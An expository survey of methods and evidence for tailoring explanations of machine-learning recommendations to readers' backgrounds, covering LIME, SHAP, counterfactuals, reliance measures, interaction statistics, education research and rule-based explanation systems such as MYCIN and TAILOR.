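# Tailoring explanations of machine-learning recommendations to users' backgrounds: methods and evidence

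## What is a tailored explanation of a machine-learning recommendation?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Its output becomes a recommendation when it is given to someone who has to make a decision, such as a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer reviewing a risk score, or a person choosing a film. The most accurate models are often so complex that even their builders cannot follow how they produce an output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining these outputs.

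A tailored explanation varies with something the system or its designers know about the reader, such as her profession, age or knowledge of AI, whereas a generic explanation gives every reader the same reasons. The idea that one format will not suit everybody is old in the field. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) remarked in *Why Should I Trust You?* that machine-learning practitioners might be able to handle a small network of probabilities, while laypeople would prefer a few weighted factors. Whether tailoring helps anyone has to be tested, because people can differ in how they read explanations without any of them benefiting from a tailored version.

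### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a symptom or a word, contributed to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that produces these scores. In their opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To get the scores, LIME makes many copies of the case with some inputs missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are a local explanation, meaning that they describe the model's behaviour near this one case and may be quite wrong about its behaviour elsewhere. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) used LIME on a model that flags toxic comments in *User Characteristics in Explainable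 AI*. In one comment, a swear word had a weight of 0.829, and the next word on LIME's list had 0.030.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which also scores inputs but calculates the scores differently. It starts from the model's average output, adds the facts of the case one at a time, and records how much each changes the prediction. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose a loan model uses only income and missed payments, and predicts a 10% chance of default on average and 30% for one applicant. Adding low income first raises the prediction by 18 percentage points, and missed payments then add 2. In the other order, missed payments add 10 and income adds 10. Income therefore scores 14 and missed payments score 6, and adding both to the average of 10 gives 30%. Lundberg and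 Lee proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions. One is that the scores plus the average output equal the prediction, which LIME's usual settings do not guarantee.

For images, feature attribution usually takes the form of a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the model's output. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants received a pneumonia model's advice with a heat map, a written explanation, both, or neither.

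Other explanations leave out scores. A system can show similar past cases, such as three earlier patients whose notes resemble the current patient's and who had the predicted outcome. Or it can give a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got one with £45,000. The applicant can understand this explanation without knowing how the model works.

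Finally, a large language model can write the explanation as ordinary text. This text is easy to reword for different readers, but it may have little to do with the computation it accompanies. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that the reasons a language model gives for its own answer support the answer but don't necessarily reflect how the model reached it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. It matters just as much when a language model rewrites another system's feature scores, which is why Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, built a checking step into their tailoring system.

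Readers can also misinterpret a faithful explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites studies in which non-experts mistook a local explanation for a general rule about the model, or inferred more from a heat map than it supported.

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) compares several of these kinds of explanation. The paper's model predicts from an admission note whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, and 32 US clinicians, most of them nurses, saw its predictions explained in four ways. Fifteen liked text from a language model best, and twelve preferred LIME's highlighted words. Nobody gave first place to highlights based on the model's internal attention weights, which sometimes fell on words like "of" and "with". Examples of similar patients ranked last for use in real clinical settings, although clinicians credited them with building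 trust more often than either kind of highlighting. One participant wanted highlights when time was short and written reasons when it was not, so the same person may want different explanations at different times. The survey recorded which explanations clinicians said they liked but did not test whether they understood the model.

### One recommendation, three readers

In an invented example, a hospital model estimates each general-ward patient's chance of needing intensive care within 24 hours. The average is 12%. For one patient, a 78-year-old man, the estimate is 41%, and the software flags him as high risk. Part of the reason is lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen.

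The data scientist who maintains the model might read this:

> The predicted probability is 0.41, and the average is 0.12. The SHAP values are +0.14 for lactate (3.1 mmol/L), +0.09 for respiratory rate (26), +0.05 for age (78), +0.04 for systolic pressure (98 mmHg) and −0.03 for oxygen saturation (97%). The lactate result is nine hours old; the software carries the last value forward.

The nurse on the ward might get an alert:

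> The patient has a high risk (41%) of intensive care within 24 hours. Breathing rate has risen from 18 to 26 since 6 a.m. Systolic blood pressure has fallen to 98. The last lactate was high, but that result is nine hours old.

And someone might tell the patient:

> A computer program checks everyone's readings on this ward, and it suggests we keep a closer eye on you today. You are breathing faster than you were this morning, and one of your blood tests was high. About six in ten people with readings like yours do not need intensive care. We will repeat the blood test now and check on you every hour.

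The model and its estimate are the same in all three. The explanations differ in six respects:

| What changes | Data scientist | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Scores, the average, how the software treats old results | Recent changes and an out-of-date test | Reasons for the extra checks and what happens next |
| Detail | Five inputs with numbers | Three inputs | Two inputs |
| Wording | Statistical | Clinical | Everyday |
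| Order | Largest score first | Newest change first | What the staff will do first, then why |
| Format | List of values | Short alert | Spoken sentences |
| Timing | At a weekly review | When the estimate rises | At the nurse's next visit |

Some of these changes can mislead users. The nurse's alert lists breathing rate first, although lactate counted for more in the model. Every statement in the alert is true, but a nurse who assumes that the first item is the most important will misunderstand the model. *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) describes a more serious version of this problem, in which a heat map for a bird classifier highlights the body because the model based its decision on the body. A map tailored to people who recognise birds by their heads would emphasise the eyes and beak instead. If the model could not have identified the bird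 from its head, the tailored map is easier to accept but less faithful to the model.

### What changes, and what it depends on

Schneider and Handali (2019) distinguish the properties of an explanation that a designer can adjust from the facts about the reader that guide the adjustment. They list three properties: complexity, the choice of which information to put forward, and presentation. The six rows of the table divide the same material more finely, which is useful in experiments. For example, in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku (2026) kept the wording of six sentences the same and changed only their order, so any difference in comprehension had to come from the order. Timing is not one of Schneider and Handali's three properties, but Conati, Verbert and colleagues treat it as central in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, where they hold that a system has to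 work out to whom, when and how to explain.

Schneider and Handali describe the reader first by prior knowledge, which they divide into AI literacy (knowledge of how learning systems work) and domain expertise (knowledge of the subject, here medicine). The data scientist may have a lot of AI literacy and little domain expertise, and the nurse the reverse. The scheme also covers the information a reader would use to make the decision herself (two doctors may look to different symptoms for the same disease), her preferences, and her purpose. For example, the data scientist is looking for faults in the model, while the nurse is deciding whom to see next. For people affected by a decision, Wachter and colleagues name three purposes: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would change it next time.

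Other researchers have looked at education, age, gender and personality. Conati and colleagues also distinguish lasting traits, such as personality or reading ability, from passing states, such as attention or mood. A system that adapts to any of these characteristics needs a user model, meaning the information it stores or infers about the reader. This information is hard to get. One AI expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) complained that "the AI doesn't really know what my knowledge level is".

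Designers often avoid this difficulty by tailoring to a job title, as in the hospital example. But the three readers differ in AI literacy, domain expertise and purpose, so if the nurse does better with her version than with the data scientist's, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Nurses also differ from one another, and one with a statistics degree might want the SHAP values.

### Tailoring the explanation versus personalizing the recommendation

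Tailoring an explanation is different from personalizing a recommendation. Film services personalize recommendations by showing subscribers different films according to their tastes. A service that tailored its explanations could recommend the same film to two people but tell one about the director and the other about the jokes. In the hospital case, the prediction and the explanation are completely separate. The prediction uses only the patient's data, so the estimate stays at 41% even though the explanation changes with the reader.

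In recommender systems, tailoring the explanation is hard to separate from tailoring the recommendation, because the same record of a person's ratings can be used both to choose a film and to explain the choice. Schneider and Handali found that nearly all the work on personalized explanation up to 2019 came from settings like this, where the model's task was already personal. They also describe training the model itself to rely on features that the reader cares about, so that a different reader gets a different model and possibly a different recommendation. Researchers testing such a system cannot attribute a benefit to the explanation alone.

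An explanation can give a reason for choosing a film without describing how the system chose it. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, note that "It is a funny comedy" may help a viewer decide even when the system picked the film because people with similar ratings liked it.

### What counts as a better explanation

Researchers judge explanations by several outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while worsening another. Two of these outcomes are perceived understanding, which is how well readers say they understand, and objective understanding, which is how well they answer questions that have correct answers. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) measured both after each explanation of a cancer-risk score by asking participants to type the name of the most important factor and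 to rate their own understanding from 0 to 10.

People's ratings of their own understanding can differ from how well they do on objective tests. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict a simulated AI's decisions from heat maps laid over line graphs. The researchers controlled how closely each map matched what the AI used, at four levels from 100% down to 55%. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their prediction accuracy only among those whose maps were fully correct. Objective tests can also give conflicting results, as some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but then described the wrong rule.

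Satisfaction is how easy or enjoyable a system is to use. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following its recommendation. Tintarev and Masthoff list trust and satisfaction among seven aims of explanation and warn that the aims can conflict. A persuasive explanation gets users to watch a film, while an effective one leads them to a choice they are still happy with afterwards. They measure effectiveness by having people rate a film from its explanation, watch it, and rate it again. A smaller gap between the two ratings means a more effective explanation.

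For most decisions the outcome that matters is appropriate reliance, which means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through the arithmetic for a system that is right two times in three. Here it is for 90 yes-or-no decisions:

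| Reader | Follows right advice (60 cases) | Follows wrong advice (30 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells good advice from bad | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| Gets it backwards | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trusts everything | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The top two readers each follow advice 60 times in 90, but one makes three times as many correct decisions as the other. More trust would help the reader who tends to follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, but the discerning reader would make 30 fewer correct decisions.

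Explanations can increase people's agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions along with a language model's answers, some right and some wrong. When the answers had no source links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. If the researchers had measured only trust or satisfaction, they would have judged these explanations a success.

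A higher "appropriate reliance" score doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, they can raise the score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no detectable evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

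One remedy is to record what people would have done on their own. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants made a decision, saw the advice, and then decided again. This allows two narrower measures. Relative AI reliance concerns people who start out wrong and switch to correct advice, while relative self-reliance concerns people who start out right and stick with their decision despite incorrect advice. A nurse who had decided to call the doctor before the alert appeared would count towards neither measure, even if she liked the explanation.

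## What result would show that tailoring works?

Evidence for tailoring has to show that giving each group its own explanation works better than giving everyone the best single one. Differences between groups are not enough, because the same explanation could still be best for all of them.

### Calculating the gain

Let Y(e,g) be the average score of group g with explanation e, and let p(g) be the group's share of all readers. The gain from tailoring is:

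> Gain = Σ_g p(g) × max_e Y(e,g) − max_e Σ_g p(g) × Y(e,g)

The part before the minus sign is the average score when every group gets the explanation that suits it best. The part after it is the highest average score possible when everyone gets the same explanation.

A hypothetical comprehension test, marked out of 100, covers two explanations of the same risk score. Half of the readers are novices and half are experts.

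| | Plain text | Technical text |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70 | 60 |
| Experts | 80 | 85 |

Tailoring gives the novices the plain text and the experts the technical one, for an average of 77.5. The average is 75 if everyone reads the plain text and 72.5 if everyone reads the technical one, so tailoring gains 2.5 points over the better single text. All of the gain comes from the experts, because the novices read the plain text either way.

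The gain also depends on the mix of readers. If one reader in ten were an expert, tailoring would add half a point. If nine in ten were experts, the technical text would become the best generic explanation, and tailoring would add one point because the few novices would no longer get that text. With these scores, the gain is largest, at about 3.3 points, when two-thirds of readers are experts.

The figures so far assume that the system classifies every reader correctly. If it misclassifies a third of each group, novices average 66.7 and experts 83.3, which returns the overall average to 75 and eliminates the gain from tailoring. With more errors, the average falls below 75. The system could default to the plain text when a reader's classification is uncertain. Because the wrong text lowers a novice's score by 10 points and an expert's by only 5, the technical text is the better choice only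 when the reader is more than twice as likely to be an expert as a novice.

If the experts' two scores were swapped, they would get 85 with the plain text and 80 with the technical one. The technical text would lower novices' scores by 10 points and experts' by 5, so the groups would still differ in how much the text matters. But the plain text would now be best for both groups, so tailoring would not improve scores.

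### Crossover interactions

When the effect of an explanation depends on who reads it, statisticians call this an interaction. Both versions of the example contain one, but only the original scores give a reason to tailor. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) describe the evidence needed to justify tailoring. They were assessing the popular claim that pupils learn better when teaching matches their personal style, such as pictures for "visual learners".

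One way to test whether tailoring works is to sort people into groups by the characteristic in question, randomly assign the members of each group to one of at least two methods, and give everyone the same test at the end. The results support tailoring only if the best method for one group is not the best for another, a pattern called a crossover interaction.

The name refers to a graph with the groups along the horizontal axis and a line for each method. Pashler and colleagues warn that the choice of axis matters. Suppose nurses score 80 with a chart and 50 with a paragraph, while doctors score 70 and 60. Both groups do better with the chart, but the lines cross if the explanations go along the horizontal axis and each profession has a line, because nurses score higher than doctors with the chart and lower with the paragraph.

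Tailoring can help even if one group always outscores the other, as in the first example, where the experts beat the novices with both texts. Pashler and colleagues also accept that sorting people may sometimes be worthwhile without a crossover, if a method helps one group and does nothing for the other. For example, if a long explanation helps only novices, experts would score the same without it and spend less time reading.

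### Four ways to test tailoring

Many studies of explanations do not use the full design, in which every group sees every explanation. Four simpler comparisons are common, and the example shows how far each can be trusted. In both columns of the next table, a designer gives novices the plain text and experts the technical one. This choice is correct in the left column but wrong in the right column, where the experts' scores are swapped.

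| Comparison | Technical text suits experts | Plain text suits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Experts against novices, all reading the plain text | +10 | +15 |
| Tailored against an old generic explanation (the technical text) | +5 | +5 |
| Tailored against the best generic explanation (the plain text) | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tailored against a mismatched control | +7.5 | +2.5 |

Only the comparison with the best generic explanation reveals the mistake.

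A study that gives experts and novices the same explanation can show that experts understand it better or trust it less. It may also identify readers who need help. But it cannot show that anyone would do better with a different explanation, because it does not test one.

Comparing a tailored explanation with an old generic one shows whether a company's new system is better than its current one, but the difference may have little to do with tailoring. In the left column, switching everyone to the plain text would have produced half of the five-point improvement. In the right column, that switch would have gained 7.5 points, more than the tailored system did. New explanations may also be shorter or better written than the old ones, which would help everybody.

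Comparing tailored explanations with the best generic one answers the practical question, but researchers first have to find out which generic explanation is best. They cannot safely use the same people both to do this and to estimate the gain. The formula never gives a negative number, so if researchers apply it to averages from a small sample, chance differences will look like a benefit from tailoring even when the groups are identical.

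One way to test tailoring is to compare it with the best single message. Tappin and colleagues did this for political ads in a 2023 study, which MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed more than 23,000 people one of many video ads or none, then used the results to find the best ad overall and to train a model that chose an ad for each type of person. They then tried both strategies on more than 5,000 other people. Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Targeting by more characteristics didn't help further, and the advantage varied a lot between the two policies the ads promoted.

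In a mismatched control, readers get an explanation tailored to a different person. Both explanations come from the same process and can be equally polished, so if readers do better with their own, the match must matter. This result is evidence of explanation fit, but it doesn't show that tailoring beats a good generic text, as the right column of the table illustrates. With two groups of equal size, the average difference between matched and mismatched explanations is exactly half the interaction, whether or not there is a crossover.

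Groups of unequal size can also produce a misleading difference. If four readers in five are novices and the plain text helps everyone by 10 points, tailored explanations will beat mismatched ones by 6 points even with no interaction, because more people in the tailored condition get the plain text. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the tailored explanations among readers so that both conditions contain the same set, as Munduku did by passing each participant's sentence order to one other participant. Shuffling weakens the contrast, however. In the first example, half of the readers would receive an explanation meant for their own group, and the difference would fall from 7.5 points to 3.75.

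A study can include both controls. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4, then a leading language model, write political messages using the reader's real characteristics (tailored), false ones (mismatched) or none (generic). On support for NATO, tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 percentage points, mismatched ones by 0.96 and generic ones by 8.37. Without the generic messages, tailoring would have looked successful. Across all four issues, the averages were 4.83 points for tailored, 3.12 for mismatched and 6.20 for generic messages, and the tailored average did not differ reliably from either of the others. Newer models may tailor better, and persuading people is different from helping them understand, but the design would work just as well for explanations.

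### Why interactions need larger samples

A study large enough to show that an explanation works on average may be far too small to show that it works differently for different people. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) derives the difference in required sample size for a balanced two-by-two experiment, where half of the participants belong to each group and half of each group receives each treatment.

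Let N be the number of participants and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The main effect is the difference between the average scores with the two treatments. Each average comes from N/2 people, so the standard error of the difference, its typical error from chance, is

> √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It involves four averages, each from N/4 people, and its standard error is

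> √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

With the same number of people, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, they need sixteen times as many to estimate it with the same precision relative to its size.

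| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The factor of sixteen therefore assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman considers this a reasonable starting point because most treatments that work do so fairly consistently, but some readers of the post saw no reason to expect that ratio. It doesn't hold for a crossover, where the effects in the two groups partly cancel out. In the novice and expert example, the main effect is 2.5 points and the interaction is 15.

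That makes the interaction fairly easy to detect, but the gain is still hard to detect. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They need about 220 readers to detect the 7.5-point advantage over a fully mismatched control, and about 2,000 to detect the 2.5-point advantage over the best generic text. Recruiting only experts would reduce the 2,000 to about 500, because novices read the same text in both conditions and so provide no information about the gain.

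Small studies are also misleading when they do detect an interaction. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, it has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. In his original 2018 post, Gelman calculates that interactions that reach significance in such a study will appear, on average, more than three times their true size. He particularly warns against running a study, failing to find the expected main effect, and then searching the interactions for something to report.

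Such weak studies are common in psychology. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, examined 159 studies and found that the median chance of detecting a typical interaction was 18%. In the simulations of *When Do Interaction/Moderation Effects Stabilize in Linear Regression?*, between 11% and 45% of estimates from samples of 100 or fewer had the wrong sign. A designer who relied on an estimate with the wrong sign would give each reader the explanation meant for the other group. The simulations used continuous measures, such as questionnaire scores. Studies of groups that researchers can identify reliably may need fewer people.

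Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a common error in which researchers find a significant effect in one group but not the other and conclude that the groups differ. Suppose an explanation raises experts' scores by 6 points and novices' by 5, and only the experts' improvement is significant. The one-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, so researchers have to test it directly.

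### What happened when education research tried this

Educational psychologists have been looking for these interactions, which they call aptitude-treatment interactions, since 1957, when Lee Cronbach urged research on how pupils' aptitudes combine with teaching methods. Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the early attempts in 1977 and found little success, which they blamed partly on weak methods and lessons that were too short.

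Later studies did better, but Pashler and colleagues describe the overall results as mixed. Many researchers expected weaker pupils to need structured teaching and stronger pupils to do better with more freedom. In a 1989 study, nine- and ten-year-olds learned fractions either from a teacher who led every step or by working through examples at their own pace. On the harder problems, weaker pupils did better with the teacher and stronger pupils did better at their own pace, as predicted. But in a 1980 study of 146 ninth-graders, stronger pupils did better on multiple-choice questions after conventional lectures, and weaker pupils did better after researching or debating the material themselves. A rule based on the fractions study would therefore have assigned some of these pupils to the wrong lessons for that test. The same pupils' essays showed no interaction between ability and teaching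 method.

Learning styles were more popular and had less support. An earlier review had listed 71 schemes for classifying learners, and companies sold the questionnaires to schools. Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have preferences and almost none that teaching to those preferences helps. They found only one study that might meet their four conditions, and they doubted it because its researchers dropped outliers without giving reasons and reported the key result only for heavily processed scores. In a better set of experiments, Massa and Mayer (2006) gave people an electronics lesson with help screens that used either text or diagrams. They tried nearly 20 ways of separating verbal from visual learners, and none showed that the two groups needed different screens. For explainable AI, this means that asking readers which explanation they like cannot establish which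 one they should get.

The evidence has become less one-sided since then. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching beat unmatched teaching by 0.31 standard deviations. However, only 26% of the learning measures showed a benefit for at least two styles, which is what a crossover requires. Both findings can hold because matched teaching can do better on average when one method is better for everybody, just as tailored explanations beat mismatched ones in the right column of the table. In one of the studies, students who pictured statements remembered more of them than students who thought about how the statements sounded, whatever their supposed style. Most of the 21 studies also fell short of the review's quality standards. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the benefit too small and too rare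 to justify testing and sorting pupils.

The evidence for tailoring to prior knowledge is much stronger. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that help that benefits beginners can hold back people who already know the subject. Step-by-step guidance helps beginners, who would otherwise have to keep many unfamiliar facts in mind at once. People with more knowledge have to read through guidance they don't need, and may also find it constraining.

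The latest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, people with little prior knowledge learned more with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while people with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support, by 0.428. This is a crossover, because the two groups need opposite treatments. If the groups were equally large and teachers could sort them perfectly, the gain formula would give tailoring an advantage of about 0.21 standard deviations over the best single method. Sorting errors would also matter less than in the novice and expert example. Teachers could misjudge up to 46% of learners before the advantage disappeared, because neither method is much better for the class as a whole.

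Real classes are harder to sort because, as Learning and the Brain points out, no exact line separates low knowledge from high. People near the middle would presumably gain little from either version. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The studies also looked at people learning a subject, often for a test, whereas a nurse reading an alert may spend a few seconds on it and wants to know which patient to see next. The meta-analysis makes knowledge of the subject a better candidate for tailoring than a preference for pictures or words, but it can't show how much a hospital's nurses would gain.

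## How do rule-based methods fit an explanation to a reader?

In rule-based methods, designers write rules for how a reader's knowledge changes an explanation, such as "leave out any step this reader already knows". Anyone can then look up why a particular reader got a particular explanation. The earliest of these methods are older than today's learning models. Researchers built them for expert systems, which are programs that reason from handwritten if-then rules.

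### Picking the steps a reader needs

MYCIN, a Stanford expert system from the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It explained its advice by displaying the rules behind it. One rule recommended combining carbenicillin with a second antibiotic against a dangerous bacterium, without explaining that the two drugs work better together. A specialist would know that, but a student might not. Users could add a number to a "why" question to get a broader summary, but they seldom did.

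Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, described a prototype that adjusts the detail of its explanations to the user. It stores medical knowledge as a causal network, in which rules link concepts, mostly as causes and effects. The person who builds the network rates each concept for complexity and, separately, for importance. The ratings in the example below come from Wallis and Shortliffe's later chapter, *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. A complex concept is not always important. The biochemistry of the hormone system is complex but unimportant for understanding most hormone disorders, whereas equally complex biochemistry is essential for understanding some storage diseases.

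Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program also keeps a number for the detail they want, which starts two points above their expertise and rises by two whenever they ask for more. It then selects concepts by this rule:

The explanation includes a concept if its complexity is at least the user's expertise and at most the desired level of detail, or if its importance is at least two points above the user's expertise. It always includes the two ends of the chain.

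The lower limit removes steps that the user probably finds obvious, and the upper limit removes steps that are too technical. The program then connects the remaining steps. If A leads to B and B leads to C, but B falls outside the limits, the user reads that A leads to C.

Suppose a user asks how overactive parathyroid glands, which sit in the neck and regulate calcium, cause kidney stones. The network has eight concepts on the path from the glands to the stones. The table shows what a novice (expertise 3, detail 5) and a more expert user (expertise 6, detail 8) would see.

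| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical signal) | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
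| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The novice reads that high blood calcium causes the stones and that overactive glands cause the high calcium. If she asks for more detail, the upper limit rises from 5 to 7, which adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine to the explanation. The expert gets four intermediate steps without having to ask. One of them, high blood calcium, fails the complexity test because it is too simple for her, but it stays in because its importance is exactly two points above her expertise.

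Rules have complexity ratings too, because a complicated mechanism can connect two simple concepts. When a rule is too complex for the user, the program adds a short explanation that its builder stored with the rule. For example, one rule is that bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The stored text explains how bilirubin gets from the fetus's blood into the fluid. The program also lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood in the fluid, to show why the sign is not conclusive.

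The system uses the same network to reason and to explain, so a shortened explanation skips steps without inventing any. This is much harder with a neural network, which has no list of named steps to choose from. SHAP or LIME can score its inputs, and a designer could rate each input for complexity, but the scores don't show how one input leads to another. Wallis and Shortliffe reported no test of whether doctors or students understood more with explanations tailored to them.

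### Different information, and not just less of it

In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), Paris objected that Wallis and Shortliffe had mainly varied the amount of detail. This is slightly unfair, because their rule would give users at levels 3 and 8 completely different intermediate steps in the kidney-stone example. But every step still describes one thing causing another, whereas Paris argued that novices and experts need different kinds of information.

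Paris based the argument on a comparison of device descriptions from adult and junior encyclopedias, school textbooks and two car manuals, one for professional mechanics and one for beginners. The comparison used about 15 descriptions from each encyclopedia and textbook and a few from the manuals. Most of the texts for knowledgeable readers listed an object's parts and their properties, while most of those for beginners described the process by which the object works.

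In its entry on the telephone, *Collier's*, an adult encyclopedia, introduces the receiver and the transmitter and then describes each in turn, noting for instance that the transmitter's diaphragm is clamped at the edges. *Britannica Junior* instead starts with someone speaking. The sound waves shake a metal disc, the disc squeezes grains of carbon together, and the current flows more easily through the packed grains.

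Paris reasons that an expert can work out from a list of parts how they fit together, so describing the process would waste her time. A novice can't work this out, even from a shorter or simpler list, and may need a longer text. Paris's program, TAILOR, described a microphone in four sentences for an expert and thirteen for a novice.

The comparison shows how writers treat different audiences, which is weaker evidence than a test of what readers understand. Children's encyclopedias also differ from those for adults in ways unrelated to knowledge of telephones. The car manuals help a little, because both were for people old enough to repair a car, but there were only two of them.

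TAILOR can also describe an object to a reader who knows part of the subject. Its user model lists the objects she understands and any basic concepts she knows, such as electricity. TAILOR describes the object's parts if she knows the object, the general type it belongs to, or at least half of the parts that make the object work. Otherwise it describes the process. It then makes a similar choice for each part.

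For example, TAILOR might describe a telephone to a reader who knows about loudspeakers but not microphones. A telephone has two main working parts, a receiver (a kind of loudspeaker) and a transmitter (a kind of microphone). Because the reader knows one of the two, TAILOR starts with a list of parts. It describes the receiver in a single sentence, as a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm. For the transmitter, it switches to the process and explains how a voice makes the diaphragm vibrate and the current vary. It then adds the objects it has described to the user model. For a telephone with three important parts, these choices can produce eight different descriptions.

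Paris called the "at least half" threshold provisional and said that setting it properly would take experiments. TAILOR described physical objects, using a database built from patent abstracts, and did not explain a model's outputs. Paris thought the approach might extend to expert systems, but with learning models a process-style explanation may not match what the model did. In the hospital example, a parts-style explanation would list lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure with their scores. A process-style explanation would tell a newcomer that tissues short of oxygen release lactate and that the body responds by breathing faster. That account comes from a medical textbook, whereas the model may have learned to use lactate only because doctors order the test for patients they are already worried about. A novice could find the process-style explanation easier to follow and come away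 with the wrong idea of how the model works.

### Choosing broad or specific terms

*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2025) describes a newer method that starts with rules a program has learned from data, such as "if education is PhD and weekly hours are above 65, then income is high". A layperson might prefer the broader terms "higher education" and "overtime". The method uses the reader's background to choose between specific and broad terms.

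It takes four inputs. Two are a dataset and a collection of learned rules. The third is a knowledge graph, a map of how concepts relate, which places "PhD" under "higher education". The last is the reader's own set of weights, which score each term in the graph from 0 to 1 according to how familiar or useful she finds it. To measure how well a rule suits her, the method takes each condition, finds the highest weight among the original term and the broader terms above it, and averages the results:

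> Preference score = (sum of the highest weight for each condition) ÷ (number of conditions)

In the paper's example, a general reader rates "higher education" 0.9 and "overtime" 0.85, so the rule worded in those terms scores their average, 0.875. A specialist rates the original terms, "PhD" and "above 65", at 0.7 and 0.9, so the rule in its original wording scores 0.8.

The method first breaks the learned rules into single conditions and groups those with related meanings. Within each group, it keeps conditions that cover at least half of the relevant cases and are right at least 70% of the time. It then merges the remaining rules in pairs, and if both mention the same attribute, it keeps the term the reader weights more highly. Finally, it multiplies each merged rule's statistical quality by its preference score and drops the rule if the product is too low. The reader's weights can therefore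 remove a reason from the explanation as well as change its wording.

Even renaming a condition can change what a rule means. In one of the paper's examples, from a dataset about incomes, a condition covering owners of incorporated businesses becomes one covering people in the labour force, a much larger group. In a heart-disease example, the patient's version replaces "any measurable ST segment depression", a pattern on a heart trace, with test results suggesting that the heart may not be getting enough oxygen. This explains what the finding might mean but omits the finding itself.

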